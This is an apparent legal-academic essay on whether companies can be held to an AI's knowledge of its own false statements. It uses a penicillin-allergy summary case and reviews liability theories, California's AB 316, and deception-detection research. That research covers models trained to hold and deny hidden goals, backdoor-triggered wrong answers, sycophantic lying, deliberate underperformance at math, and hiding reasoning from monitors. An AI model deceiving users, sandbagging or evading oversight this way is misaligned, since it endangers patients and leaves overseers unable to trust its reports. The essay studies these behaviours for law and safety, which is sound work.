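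The court's answer to the Nostradamus objection is still useful, because a judge could ask whether people at the developer knew that the assistant tended to follow hints even when the record contradicted them, and kept selling it. But knowing that some summaries will be false is weaker than knowing that this one was, so a claim that requires knowledge of the particular falsehood would still fail.

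### Ayres and Balkin: risky agents without intentions

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that the law should largely stop looking for a guilty mind when AI causes harm. In their view, current AI programs have no intentions in the human sense, so a rule that depends on intention could let people escape liability for harm they cause through AI. They propose that the law treat the programs as agents that create risks, and hold the people and companies behind them responsible.

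Ayres and Balkin propose two methods, both borrowed from existing law. The first is to ascribe intention to an AI program by presuming that it intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. Similarly, tort law already treats people who know their act is substantially certain to cause a result as if they had wanted it.

The second is to apply an objective standard, which judges conduct regardless of what anyone thought. Where the law would require recklessness, knowledge or purpose for a human to be liable, those who design, maintain and use an AI would instead have to act reasonably. Where a human would face negligence or strict liability, the same rule would apply to the AI. Nobody should get a lower duty of care by substituting an AI for a human agent.

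Ayres and Balkin mainly argue that the law sometimes requires proof of a guilty mind to protect people's liberty, and an AI program has no liberty to protect. In defamation, for example, a public figure has to show that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. Without that rule, people might be too afraid of lawsuits to say things that are true and important. An AI program can't be frightened into silence, so Ayres and Balkin see no reason to give it the same protection.

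They apply this to a model that invents crimes and attributes them to a real person. A court should compare the model to a defectively designed product, not to a reckless journalist. Its designers should choose training data carefully, filter and test the output, and warn users when a falsehood is especially likely or dangerous. Users should take reasonable steps to check the output before they publish it.

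On this approach, the patient in version C doesn't have to prove that the model registered the allergy. A developer can foresee that an assistant trained to please its users will sometimes follow a doctor's hint, and the court would ask whether the developer took reasonable precautions. But fabrications and oversights are foreseeable too, so the court would treat versions A and B the same way as C.

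The two methods are hard to combine when the law punishes knowledge more severely than carelessness. A court that presumes the assistant intended every foreseeable falsehood could make an ordinary design failure look like fraud, while a court that asks only about reasonable care might make the developer pay triple damages for negligence. Ayres and Balkin don't seem to want either result. When they discuss copyright, where willful infringement increases the damages, they accept that a language model can't infringe willfully and ask instead whether people acted reasonably.

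The Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act, introduced in the Senate in December 2023, would have addressed this problem directly. It would have removed the scienter requirement for certain securities violations involving AI, unless the defendant had taken reasonable steps to prevent them. It didn't become law. A health care version could excuse a developer that had tested its assistant with leading questions and corrected the errors it found.

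### Gervais and Nay: intent as a legal tool

Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent*, think Ayres and Balkin put too much weight on what AI lacks. They argue that courts use intent to decide which promises are binding, whom to blame and which risks need closer attention, and that legal intent was never simply a description of someone's state of mind. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a Virginia court enforced a contract to sell a farm although the seller said he had been joking, because his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed a serious offer. Courts also convict corporations of crimes that require intent, even though corporations have no minds either.

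Gervais and Nay therefore separate the question of whether an AI is a legal person from the question of how to attribute its conduct. They would answer no to the first and still let a court treat the conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, with a human or company bearing the consequences. They give five factors:

1. Autonomy and initiative: how far the system chooses its own actions and strategies without human control at the time.
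2. Goal persistence: whether it adapts to obstacles and keeps pursuing the same objective.
3. Inducement of reliance: whether its design predictably leads people to trust it.
4. Opacity: whether anyone, including its designers, can explain or reconstruct what it did.
5. Deployment context: whether it operates in a high-risk field, such as health care, or among vulnerable people.

The first two factors do little to help the allergy patient, because the assistant summarized a record on request and pursued no goal over time. The other three favor the patient, because a clinical summary invites trust, nobody can fully reconstruct why the model wrote the line, and Gervais and Nay name health care as a field that justifies a lower threshold. Gervais and Nay assign the factors no weights, so a court could reasonably go either way.

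None of the factors depends on whether the model had the right answer. The assistant is as opaque and trusted when it fills a blank in version A as when it contradicts the chart in version C. The test could therefore make a company answerable for an AI's "intent" without distinguishing a fabrication from a knowing falsehood.

Gervais and Nay support the goal-persistence factor with an experiment. They asked an AI agent to build a working server and introduced faults such as missing files and denied permissions. In 50 trials, the agent often changed its methods and sometimes gave up, but it never switched to a different objective. This is reasonable evidence that an agent can pursue a programming task persistently, but it has little bearing on a sentence that an assistant generates in a few seconds.

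They expect the answer to vary by area of law. The same system might meet the threshold for intent in tort but not in criminal law, where they would punish only people who recklessly exposed others to danger. This flexibility is attractive in theory, but developers and insurers would find it hard to predict how a court would rule.

### A formula for what a company knows

Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, proposes measuring corporate knowledge. The proposal draws on a philosophical theory that a notebook or phone can be part of a person's mind if the person uses it as a memory. A company's databases and AI systems could likewise be part of its mind. Whether the company knows something would then depend on how quickly and reliably it can find it out.

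Perrier gives each procedure for establishing a fact a score between 0 and 1:

*s* = (1 − *e*) / (1 + *T*/*τ*)

*T* is the expected time or other cost of the procedure, *τ* is a reference time that suits the context, and *e* is the total error rate. The error rate combines the chances of failing to retrieve the right information (*r*), misstating it (*g*) and failing to verify it properly (*v*):

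*e* = 1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *g*)(1 − *v*)

The second formula assumes that the three kinds of error are independent. The company's score for a fact is the score of its best available procedure. The company counts as knowing the fact if that score reaches a threshold, which would depend on the stakes and the legal standard.

Suppose the hospital's software can look up the allergy field in one second, with a 1% chance of a retrieval error and a 1% chance of a verification error. No language model is involved, so *g* is zero. The total error rate is about 2%, and with a reference time of one minute the score is 0.96. An equally accurate hour-long search of paper files would score less than 0.02. With a threshold of 0.95, the hospital knows about the allergy if it has the software, but not if it has only the paper files.

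Perrier then matches the scores to legal states of mind. A company has actual knowledge if it ran a sufficiently reliable procedure that confirmed the fact, and constructive knowledge (what it should have known) if it could have run one but didn't. It is willfully blind if it suspected the truth and deliberately avoided a cheap, reliable check. It is reckless if it relied on a procedure despite evidence that the procedure was unreliable, and negligent if its systems were generally too poor to discover important facts.

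In version C, the hospital would probably have constructive knowledge, because it ran the assistant that gave the wrong answer and a simple lookup would have given the right one. The result is the same in version B. In version A, no search of the hospital's records could find an allergy that nobody had recorded. The formula therefore separates the cases by whether the information was accessible, regardless of what the model represented. That could change if someone developed an easy and reliable test of the model's internal state, because the test would be another procedure the developer could have run.

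The precision is partly an illusion, because someone still has to choose the reference time and the threshold. If a court shortened the reference time in the example from a minute to ten seconds, the score would fall from 0.96 to 0.89 and the hospital would no longer "know" about the allergy, even though nothing about the hospital had changed.

Perrier's medical device example also contains a mistake. A manufacturer promises a failure rate below 0.05%, but its monitoring system reliably finds a rate of 0.1%. Perrier concludes that the claim of safety gets a low score and is therefore false. But the score measures how well a procedure can establish a claim, so a low score would mean only that the company doesn't know the device is safe. To show that the company knows the device is unsafe, Perrier needs a high score for the opposite claim. The monitoring system could probably supply one. He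 is still right that a company that receives such a result and does nothing is in a much worse position than one that never had it.

### Tracing responsibility through a graph

In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose using the AI's behavior as evidence about the people behind it. They treat the system's goals as a stand-in for human intent, its ability to predict outcomes as a stand-in for foresight, and its safeguards as evidence of how much care the developer took.

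They then draw a causal graph. Its nodes are people, companies and AI systems, but only the people and companies can be liable. Arrows show who or what influenced whom, and each arrow has a label describing the interaction and a weight showing how much it matters legally. A court would set the weight by considering the three features. For version C, the graph might include these arrows:

| Arrow | Label | Evidence that would add weight |
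|---|---|---|
| Developer to assistant | Training and design | Tests showed that it followed hints against the record |
| Hospital to assistant | Deployment | Nobody tried leading questions before installing it |
| Doctor to assistant | The request | The doctor said that no allergy was expected |
| Assistant to doctor | The summary | The line had no link to the allergy entry |

For version C, the most important part of the proposal is how it treats the system's own records. Mukherjee and Chang imagine an AI agent that logs a warning that it is probably about to infringe copyright, then proceeds. They would use the log as evidence that the developer should have known. They compare the developer to a drug company that calls a side effect unforeseeable when its own trial data predicted it. If the allergy assistant's log showed that it had extracted "penicillin" before writing "no known drug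 allergies", the patient could make a similar argument.

The comparison is imperfect because a drug company employs people to analyze its trial data, whereas nobody may ever open the log of a single summary. A pattern of similar entries would be much stronger evidence than one entry among millions, especially if the developer could have searched for the pattern automatically.

Mukherjee and Chang go further and suggest that what a model learned from its training data can also count towards the developer's constructive knowledge. They leave the limits to the courts. Some limits would be necessary, because a model trained on much of the internet has learned from text about nearly every medical risk, and its developer could seldom call a risk unforeseeable. The training data would still not include facts about the particular patient, such as an allergy.

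The proposal also relies on the collective-knowledge doctrine to establish corporate intent, a use of the doctrine that most courts have not accepted. The graph's weights are judgments that lawyers would dispute, as they already dispute each defendant's share of the blame, so the graph doesn't calculate liability. But it would make a judge consider each relationship separately, which would help most when several companies had supplied parts of the product.

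### Unseen states and convenient delegation

The main objection to attributing a model's knowledge to a company is that it could punish the company for a falsehood it had no way to detect or correct. The hospital can't inspect the internal state of a proprietary model. The developer may be able to, but it can't review every summary in every hospital as the model writes it.

Supporters of attribution can answer that an employer has to pay for a clerk's lie even though it can't read the clerk's mind either. That is a good answer on who should compensate the patient but a weaker one on punishment, which often requires more than a single employee's guilty knowledge, as punitive damages do in California. Ayres and Balkin can avoid most of the objection because they would judge a company by its precautions, which it can observe.

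The objection to refusing attribution is that companies could escape liability by delegating work to machines. A hospital that replaced its clerk with the assistant would still get the summaries but would no longer face claims based on what the clerk knew. The developer never saw the patient, the hospital didn't train the model, and the doctor didn't write the line in the summary. Gervais and Nay worry that each party could blame the system's autonomy, leaving no one responsible.

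Opponents can reply that these companies would still face negligence and product claims, so the patient could be compensated without anyone pretending that software has a guilty mind. If a company chose software to avoid knowing things, a court could also examine the purpose of the person who made that decision. This reply is stronger against deliberate schemes than against ordinary purchasing, where a hospital buys the assistant to save time and, without anyone planning it, no person knows that an output is false.

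The objections are easier to reconcile if courts treat compensation and punishment separately. Courts can make a company pay for harm from an AI's falsehood without attributing the model's knowledge to the company. Before punishing the company, they could require evidence that people there knew about that kind of falsehood and tolerated it. This approach would borrow the most useful part of *Quoine* and require little new doctrine. The developer in version C would go unpunished if it had tested carefully and found no sign of the problem, which seems fair.

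### California's AB 316

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which took effect in January 2026, addresses one form of the delegation problem. When a plaintiff alleges that AI caused harm, a defendant who developed, modified or used the AI may not argue that it "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The statute defines AI broadly enough to cover a record summarizer, and its rule applies to the developer, a vendor that adapted the model, the hospital and the doctor.

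The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) found no example of a defendant winning by arguing that the AI itself was responsible. The best-known attempt was in Canada, where Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline called the chatbot a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars.

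Business groups feared that the California bill would also keep out legitimate evidence about how an AI behaved. The California Legislature (2025) amended the bill that September to clarify which defenses remained. The final statute lets defendants present any other affirmative defense, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and evidence that another person or entity was partly at fault.

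In version C, the developer therefore can't argue that the assistant decided on its own to ignore the chart. The developer can still argue that nobody could have foreseen this, or that the doctor's hint was partly to blame. The argument about foreseeability may sound much like the forbidden one. Because the statute doesn't define "autonomously", courts will have to decide when evidence that an AI behaved unpredictably becomes a claim that it acted autonomously. The developer probably can't assign part of the fault to the assistant as another "entity" either, since that would bring back the defense the statute bars.

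AB 316 doesn't mention knowledge or intent. According to the committee's analysis, written before the September amendments, plaintiffs would still have to prove every element of their claims. For fraud, that includes scienter. A developer that says none of its employees knew the line was false is denying part of the plaintiff's case, not blaming the AI. The statute stops a company from using the model's independence as a defense, but it doesn't attribute the model's knowledge to the company.

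## Can tests show whether a model knew that its statement was false?

A court willing to attribute a model's knowledge to a company would still need evidence that the model knew its statement was false. Researchers have several tests for this, and the best work very well in the laboratory, but none of the published tests appears to have been validated on clinical notes. Some also measure something other than knowledge, such as uncertainty or the effect of a hint.

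### What it means for a model to believe something

Nobody can look up a model's beliefs, so researchers need a rule for assigning them. Hollinsworth and colleagues treat a model as believing a statement if at least one of these is true:

1. The text in front of the model contains clear evidence for the statement, for example because a database lookup has just returned it.
2. The model makes the statement once the researchers remove whatever was pushing it to say the opposite, changing as little else as possible.
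3. The model's training required it to absorb the statement, because it could not have predicted its training data well otherwise.

A knowing falsehood is contextual if it contradicts a belief the model got from the text it was given, and introspective otherwise. Well-known facts fall in between. They come from training, but almost any competent model has learned that Tylenol is acetaminophen, so it hardly matters which model wrote a sentence that contradicts this.

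The definition depends on what the model believes, so a statement can count as a knowing falsehood even if it turns out to be true. Suppose a chart wrongly lists a penicillin allergy, and the assistant omits it from its summary to match the doctor's expectation. The summary is accurate, but the assistant contradicted the evidence it had.

The rule about context would wrongly count the oversight in version B of the allergy case as a knowing falsehood, because the penicillin entry was in the model's context. The other two rules avoid this mistake, because version B involved no pressure to answer falsely that could be removed, and the model's training didn't include this patient's allergies.

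Hollinsworth and colleagues needed a rule they could apply to 163,016 training transcripts without testing each model's beliefs. They estimate that 0.74% of their labels are wrong, but they got that figure by having Claude Fable 5 apply much the same definition, so it doesn't measure how often oversights meet the definition of a lie.

### Running the same record again

The cheapest test needs only the original input and the same version of the software. An expert runs the assistant on the record ten times, say, and groups the answers by meaning, so that "no known drug allergies" and "NKDA" count as one answer. Farquhar and colleagues' measure, semantic entropy, is based on this procedure. In its simplest form, if a share *p*ᵢ of the answers falls into group *i*, the entropy in bits is:

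*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

Ten answers with the same meaning give an entropy of 0. Eight answers of "none" and two of "penicillin" give about 0.72, and an even split gives 1. A high value means the answer depended largely on chance.

In version B, the assistant would probably find the allergy on some runs and miss it on others, so the entropy would be high. It could easily write "none" every time in version A, where the record was blank, and could also do so in version C, where the input includes the doctor's hint. The test could therefore identify the oversight but fail to distinguish a fabrication from a knowing falsehood, because the entropy could be zero for both.

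Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to catch arbitrary answers, so this limit isn't a flaw in the method. But an expert who reports low entropy has shown only that the model's answers were consistent, and a lawyer shouldn't accept this as evidence that the model knew anything.

### Removing the pressure

A more informative test is to ask the model the same question neutrally and under pressure. If it answers correctly only when asked neutrally, it had access to the right answer and something about the pressure changed the output.

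In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) separated cases where a model doesn't hold the correct answer in its parameters from cases where it holds the answer but still gets the question wrong. They found the second kind of error in every model and dataset they examined. Different models made these errors on different questions, so the researchers recommend training detectors on examples from the particular model. But such an error doesn't show that the model knew its statement was false, just as people regularly misspell words they know how to spell.

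In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) turned the comparison into a standard procedure. Their roughly 1,500 examples each give the model a reason to misstate a checkable fact, perhaps in a press statement or a grant proposal. They then ask the model about the same fact three times without the pressure, adding two indirect questions for yes-or-no facts. Another language model identifies what each reply asserts, and a program compares the results. If the neutral answers are inconsistent, the model has no belief to contradict, so its pressured answer doesn't count as a lie.

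The published lying rates, which ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2, are for models that are now old. A more lasting result is that models trained with more computing power were more accurate on neutral questions but, if anything, lied more under pressure. A vendor therefore can't show that its assistant is honest by citing its accuracy.

The problem of overlooked evidence also affects the MASK benchmark. According to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), one of MASK's six categories supplies the facts in the model's instructions and includes no neutral questions. Results in that category therefore rest on the assumption that the model has taken in those facts.

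An expert in the allergy case could get better evidence by running the assistant on the record 20 times with the doctor's hint and 20 times without it. If the assistant reported the penicillin allergy in 19 runs without the hint but only 2 with it, that would be strong evidence that the hint caused the false line. If it reported the allergy in 12 runs either way, an oversight would be the better explanation.

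But the comparison can't show whether the hint changed the assistant's belief or only made the assistant misstate it. For this reason, Ren and colleagues avoided prompts that offer new evidence. A doctor who mentions that no allergy is expected is offering weak evidence, so version C would not qualify as a MASK example. Shapira and colleagues' account of sycophancy, in which a model gives too much weight to what the user says, also fits the results.

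In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and found it very hard to get Gemini to abandon the claim. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. They concluded that the first instruction had probably changed what the model believed about itself, so its false statements were better described as honest.

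They also object that a model may be playing a role. One MASK prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who must reassure the President about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied in the style of a novel, describing its own "ramrod straight" posture before assuring him that all was well. An actor who says something false on stage isn't lying. This objection is weaker in a hospital, because a request to summarize a patient's record doesn't look like fiction, but it is still a good reason not to apply MASK's lying rates to clinical software.

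### Asking the model about its own answer

Experts can also ask the model whether it told the truth, since models often admit to a lie when asked directly.

In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate both how likely each answer was to be true and how firmly they could defend it. Models tended to rate deceptive answers low for truth but noticeably higher for defensibility. The low truth rating was the more useful warning sign.

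Researchers usually measure such tests by AUC, the chance that the test gives a randomly chosen deceptive answer a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen honest one. Random guessing would score 50%. When nobody had told the models to say anything false, the truth rating scored between 72% and 88% in two models on two benchmarks. It reached 99% when the data included answers from models instructed to be wrong, but that figure may partly reflect differences between the instructions.

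These scores partly measure agreement between two models, because another language model read each answer and its written reasoning and decided whether the answer was deceptive. Human annotators mostly agreed with its decisions, which makes the labels more credible, but nobody could independently verify what the tested model believed.

The method can also fail completely. Asad and colleagues tested models that other researchers had trained to answer factual questions wrongly whenever an irrelevant trigger, such as a female name, appeared. Two of these models rated their false answers as 84% and 87% likely to be true, on average. In version D, where the vendor had tuned the product to suppress allergy warnings, the assistant might similarly rate "no known drug allergies" as true. The model would then pass the test, even though people at the vendor knew what they had done.

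Some claims require knowledge at the time the statement was made. Asad and colleagues trained a model to prefer unethical answers, then asked it to review its own deceptive responses. It recognized at least 95% of them as deceptive. The researchers could detect this recognition in the model's internal activity during the review, but they found no evidence of it while the model was writing the responses. A model that recognizes on review that its statement was false therefore did not necessarily know this when it made the statement.

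Developers could train models to report their own lies more reliably. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) suggests rewarding a model for confessing when someone asks whether it lied, but leaves this to future work. However, trainers can reward a true confession only where they already know that the model lied, so its confessions in other cases would need separate validation.

### Reading the model's activations

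A probe works on the model's activations, the lists of numbers the model computes as it processes each token. Researchers label statements as honest or false, record the activations for each, and fit a small classifier to tell the two groups apart. In the simplest version, the classifier multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. If the total exceeds a threshold, the probe flags the statement. A lower threshold catches more falsehoods but also flags more honest statements.

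Early results overstated how well tests could detect lies. A 2025 study reported that a simple probe caught at least 96% of lies while flagging 1% of ordinary answers. Cooney and colleagues found an error in the code that set the threshold, and when they corrected it, the share of lies caught fell to 73%. An opposing expert would want to examine the code as well as the reported result.

Cooney and colleagues also doubted that the models in earlier tests had been lying. Researchers had typically trained a model to make a false statement and assumed that it still believed the truth, but it might have come to believe the falsehood or learned to repeat it automatically. They therefore trained 13 models with hidden habits and looked for signs that each model acted on what it denied. One model denied knowing the user's gender but used the feminine form of the verb when it translated "I went to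 the bakery" into French for the same kind of user.

An expert could look for similar evidence in version C. If the assistant wrote "no known drug allergies" but left penicillins out of a list of suitable antibiotics, it had evidently used the information it omitted. Smith and colleagues regard actions that contradict a speaker's words as the most convincing evidence of deception, but note that an investigator has few actions to examine when a system only produces text.

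When Cooney and colleagues instructed models to lie, three detectors that used activations or word probabilities had a median balanced accuracy of 81% to 85%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest statements cleared, so guessing scores 50%. On the models with trained habits, the same detectors scored between 50% and 65%. The researchers concluded that current detectors couldn't support confident claims about what a model believes.

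Four months later, Hollinsworth and colleagues got much better results with more training data and a more elaborate probe. Their probe reads six of the model's layers at every token of the last question and answer. They usually add a follow-up question, such as "Did you respond truthfully?", and compare the probe's scores when they fill in "Yes" and "No". Most of the training transcripts came from other models, and every labeled falsehood could be identified from the transcript. They then tested whether the probe could also catch introspective falsehoods.

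One of their experiments resembles version C. They selected exam questions that a model had answered the same way ten times out of ten and added a hint pointing to a different answer. On all but the smallest models, the probe flagged between 53% and 97% of the answers that followed the hint and at most 7% of those that didn't. On two small models, it also flagged many of the honest answers.

The figures are impressive, but the follow-up question was whether the model would have given the same answer *without* the hint. "Yes" is false whenever the hint changed the answer, even if the hint persuaded the model that the new answer was correct. In the allergy case, such a reading could show that the doctor's remark had influenced the summary, but not that the model still represented the patient as allergic.

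Another experiment used politically sensitive questions that Chinese models often answer falsely. The probes had an AUC of at least 98% on all but the smallest model. But the researchers used only answers that a judge model had rated as clearly deceptive or clearly truthful, which left out 81% to 92% of each model's answers. A statement disputed in a lawsuit may well resemble the unclear answers they left out.

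### The same denial, true for one model and false for another

Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to recommend a fictional cloud computing company, Bird Labs, to business customers and to deny having this goal. They compared its denials with those of another model that really didn't have the goal. No reader could have told the false denials from the true ones from the transcripts alone, but the probe distinguished them with an AUC of 99.5%. At the threshold the researchers chose, it flagged 94% of the false denials and 3% of the true ones.

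The researchers removed the models' written reasoning before running the probe on the activations, so the probe could not have relied on an admission there. But they used that reasoning to select the examples, keeping only false denials where it revealed the hidden goal. The test therefore excluded cases in which the model's knowledge was less obvious.

The Bird Labs model was also the easiest of the eight the researchers tried. The table shows how many false denials three methods caught, with each method's threshold set to flag at most 2% of honest answers. "Self-report" is how strongly the model leaned towards "No" when asked if it had responded truthfully. An activation oracle is a version of the model trained to answer questions about recorded activations.

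| Habit the model was trained to have and deny | Probe | Self-report | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommending Bird Labs | 94% | 89% | 99% |
| Covertly promoting animal welfare | 50% | 35% | 42% |
| Assuming that the user is a woman | 48% | 74% | 92% |
| Flattering researchers from one company | 42% | 7% | 13% |
| Inventing citations | 37% | 28% | 31% |
| Assuming that the user is a man | 25% | 61% | 88% |
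| Promoting itself | 17% | 43% | 44% |
| Underperforming at math in English | 5% | 6% | 6% |
| Median | 40% | 39% | 43% |

The citation model is the most relevant to medicine, and the probe missed nearly two-thirds of its lies. The test covered the model's later denial that it invents citations, so it didn't measure whether a probe could detect an invented citation in the original answer.

The median in the self-report column is almost the same as the probe's. At least with these models, an expert with access to the word probabilities could therefore get much of the probe's benefit by asking the model a question. Smith and colleagues warn that direct questions would fail on a model trained to hide its lies more thoroughly.

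None of the methods detected more than 6% of the lies about math. Hollinsworth and colleagues suspect that, in a conversation with no math, the model didn't represent itself as having the habit. When they placed an example of the behavior earlier in the conversation, the probe's AUC rose from 63% to 93%. An expert who gave a probe only the disputed sentence from an exchange might similarly miss something.

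A line in the Bird Labs model's instructions identified the user as either a business customer or a free user, and the model promoted the company only to business customers. It denied having this goal to both groups, but the probe flagged just 2% of the denials to free users. The researchers suggest that the model may, in a sense, believe different things about itself in the two settings. Expert evidence about one configuration of a product may therefore not apply to another, even if the two differ only by a single line of instructions that no doctor sees.

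### How much a positive reading proves

Suppose a court tested 10,000 disputed statements with a probe for clinical summaries that performed as well as the one in the Bird Labs experiment. If 100 of the statements (1%) were knowing falsehoods, the probe would flag 94 of them. It would also flag 297 (3%) of the other 9,900. Only 94 of the 391 flagged statements, or about 24%, would be knowing falsehoods.

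In general, if a share *p* of the disputed statements are knowing falsehoods, the chance that a flagged statement is one of them is:

0.94*p* / [0.94*p* + 0.03(1 − *p*)]

This passes 50% when *p* is about 3%. The table gives the result for several values of *p*. It also repeats the calculation for a probe with the median performance across all eight models (40% of lies caught, with a 2% false-positive rate).

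| Share of disputed statements that are knowing falsehoods | Positive reading is right, Bird Labs probe | Positive reading is right, median probe |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 24% | 17% |
| 3% | 49% | 38% |
| 10% | 78% | 69% |
| 50% | 97% | 95% |

The value of a negative result depends much more on the quality of the probe. If 10% of the disputed statements were knowing falsehoods, a negative result from the Bird Labs probe would reduce the chance that a particular statement was one of them from 10% to 0.7%. A negative result from the median probe would reduce it only to about 6%, which would not be enough for a developer to clear its product.

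All these rates come from laboratory experiments in which researchers gave a model a secret and asked about it. Nobody has published equivalent rates for medical summaries. The false positive rate could be higher or lower for an AI scribe that overlooks a line in a long record than for a model that truthfully denies an interest in cloud computing.

The starting share of knowing falsehoods is just as uncertain, because no study has measured it in real care. It also depends on which statements people dispute. If a hospital ran a probe on every summary, the share would probably be tiny and most alarms would be false. If a doctor had supplied a hint and the error vanished when the model was rerun without it, a much higher starting share would be reasonable in that case, perhaps high enough for the probe to settle whether a knowing falsehood was more likely than not. But the reruns and the probe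 may both be detecting the hint's influence, and a court that treated them as independent would then count the same evidence twice.

More data could fix the error rates. Smith and colleagues also object that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, and more data alone wouldn't solve that. A stick insect deceives birds without intending to, and a model can likewise learn a misleading response as a reflex. Shi and colleagues, whose taxonomy treats reflexes and strategies as two ends of a scale, expect a strategic deceiver to represent the listener's beliefs as well as the truth. This is still a prediction, but if it is right, probes could also look for a representation of the listener's beliefs.

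Hollinsworth and colleagues avoid part of this objection by detecting knowing falsehoods instead of deceptive intent. Smith and colleagues agree that this makes examples easier to find but note that the labels still depend on what the model believes. They add that falsehoods may not all leave a similar trace inside the model. A probe that recognizes a lie about a hidden goal could therefore miss a lie about an allergy, and only tests on lies about allergies would reveal this.

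### What the written reasoning can prove

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. If the log of version C contained a sentence like "The chart lists penicillin, but the doctor expects no allergies, so I will leave it out", the patient would have little need for a probe to show what the model knew. Smith and colleagues agree that a plainly stated intention to deceive is usually unambiguous. In Cooney and colleagues' tests, a second model that read the reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 82% on trained lies, well above every other detector. The comparison favored this method because the researchers had kept only lies whose reasoning revealed the model's belief.

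An innocent-looking log is much weaker evidence. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) recommended checking models' written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but warned that this would miss some cases and that the opportunity to monitor models this way might be fragile.

Training can make a model's written reasoning less reliable as evidence of what it knew. Smith and colleagues point out that a model trained with rewards that depend on its written reasoning may learn to obscure that reasoning. Hollinsworth and colleagues report numerous incidents in which developers accidentally trained leading models this way. A developer that penalized its AI medical assistant for writing about pleasing the doctor could therefore remove such statements from the logs without reducing the number of false summaries. An expert who relies on a log should find out whether the developer ever rewarded or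 penalized the model for what it wrote there.

Newer models also need to write out less of their working. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported in December 2026 that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. In the technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues say that some are weakening faster than they expected. For example, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved math problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The previous best among the models tested was problems that would take such a student about six minutes.

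Dropping one allergy from a summary is far easier than solving a 40-minute math problem. A model would not need to write out its reasoning to do it, so the absence of incriminating reasoning proves very little about version C.

AISI also found that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The tests used explicit instructions, so they don't show how often models do this in ordinary use. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says that AI monitors typically read an agent's actions and written reasoning, so such omissions could weaken a common safeguard. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

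Anthropic has more access to its models' activations than any outside expert is likely to get. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that investigations of a model's misbehavior often depend on what it was "thinking" at the time, and that models now do more of this thinking outside their written reasoning. Anthropic found, for example, that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. In Lindsey's view, this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy techniques that inspect a model's activations directly.

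## How could a claimant prove it when the model cannot easily be inspected?

A patient injured by a false allergy entry usually starts with little evidence beyond the entry itself. The hospital, the vendor that sold the assistant and often a third company that runs the underlying model hold the rest. The patient's lawyer has to work out what records exist and request them before anyone deletes them.

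### What evidence exists, and who has it

| Evidence | Who usually has it | How long it may last |
|---|---|---|
| The exact text the model received, including retrieved records | Hospital or vendor, sometimes the model company | Weeks to years, depending on contracts and settings |
| The output | Hospital, though the signed note may differ from the draft | Usually years, if it became part of the medical record |
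| The model's written reasoning | Often only the model company | The company may never store it |
| Model version and settings | Vendor and model company | As long as they keep release records |
| Test results, complaints and records of changes | Vendor | At least ten years for devices sold in the EU, otherwise often up to the vendor |
| Weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) | Model company | Until the company deletes them |

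The first row matters most because every later test depends on it. The patient's current chart is a poor substitute, since someone may have added the allergy after the reaction, or the software may have cut off a long record before sending it to the model.

The text may also include material that the user never sees, such as the vendor's standing instructions or stored notes from earlier conversations. The complaint that Tech Justice Law filed for Winters describes an April 2025 update that let ChatGPT build up memories from a user's past chats in the background. If that is right, an expert who typed Winters's questions into a new GPT-4o account would not recreate his conversation.

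An expert who wants to see what the assistant tends to write can rerun the case many times with the same input, version and settings. Studying the original answer requires the model's weights. Companies don't normally store activations, but an expert can recompute them almost exactly by feeding the original prompt, reasoning and answer back through the model. If the reasoning is missing, the recomputed activations will be different, because the reasoning was part of the model's input when it wrote the answer.

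Model companies retire old models, which ends ordinary access but doesn't necessarily destroy the weights. Anthropic, for example, promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists.

Winters wants the court to make OpenAI "permanently destroy" GPT-4o or stop offering it, and delete the training data OpenAI built from consumers' use of the model. He would get this only after winning, so it shouldn't damage his own case. But the Turner-Scott and Lines cases also concern GPT-4o, and if OpenAI destroyed it, nobody could rerun the conversations in those cases. A court could instead order OpenAI to withdraw the model and keep a sealed copy until the other cases end.

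### Keeping the logs

In the United States, people and companies must preserve relevant evidence once they can reasonably expect a lawsuit. A hospital can probably expect one soon after a severe allergic reaction. The vendor may not hear about the reaction for months, while its systems go on deleting old logs. The patient's lawyer should therefore write to the vendor and the model company early and ask them to keep the logs.

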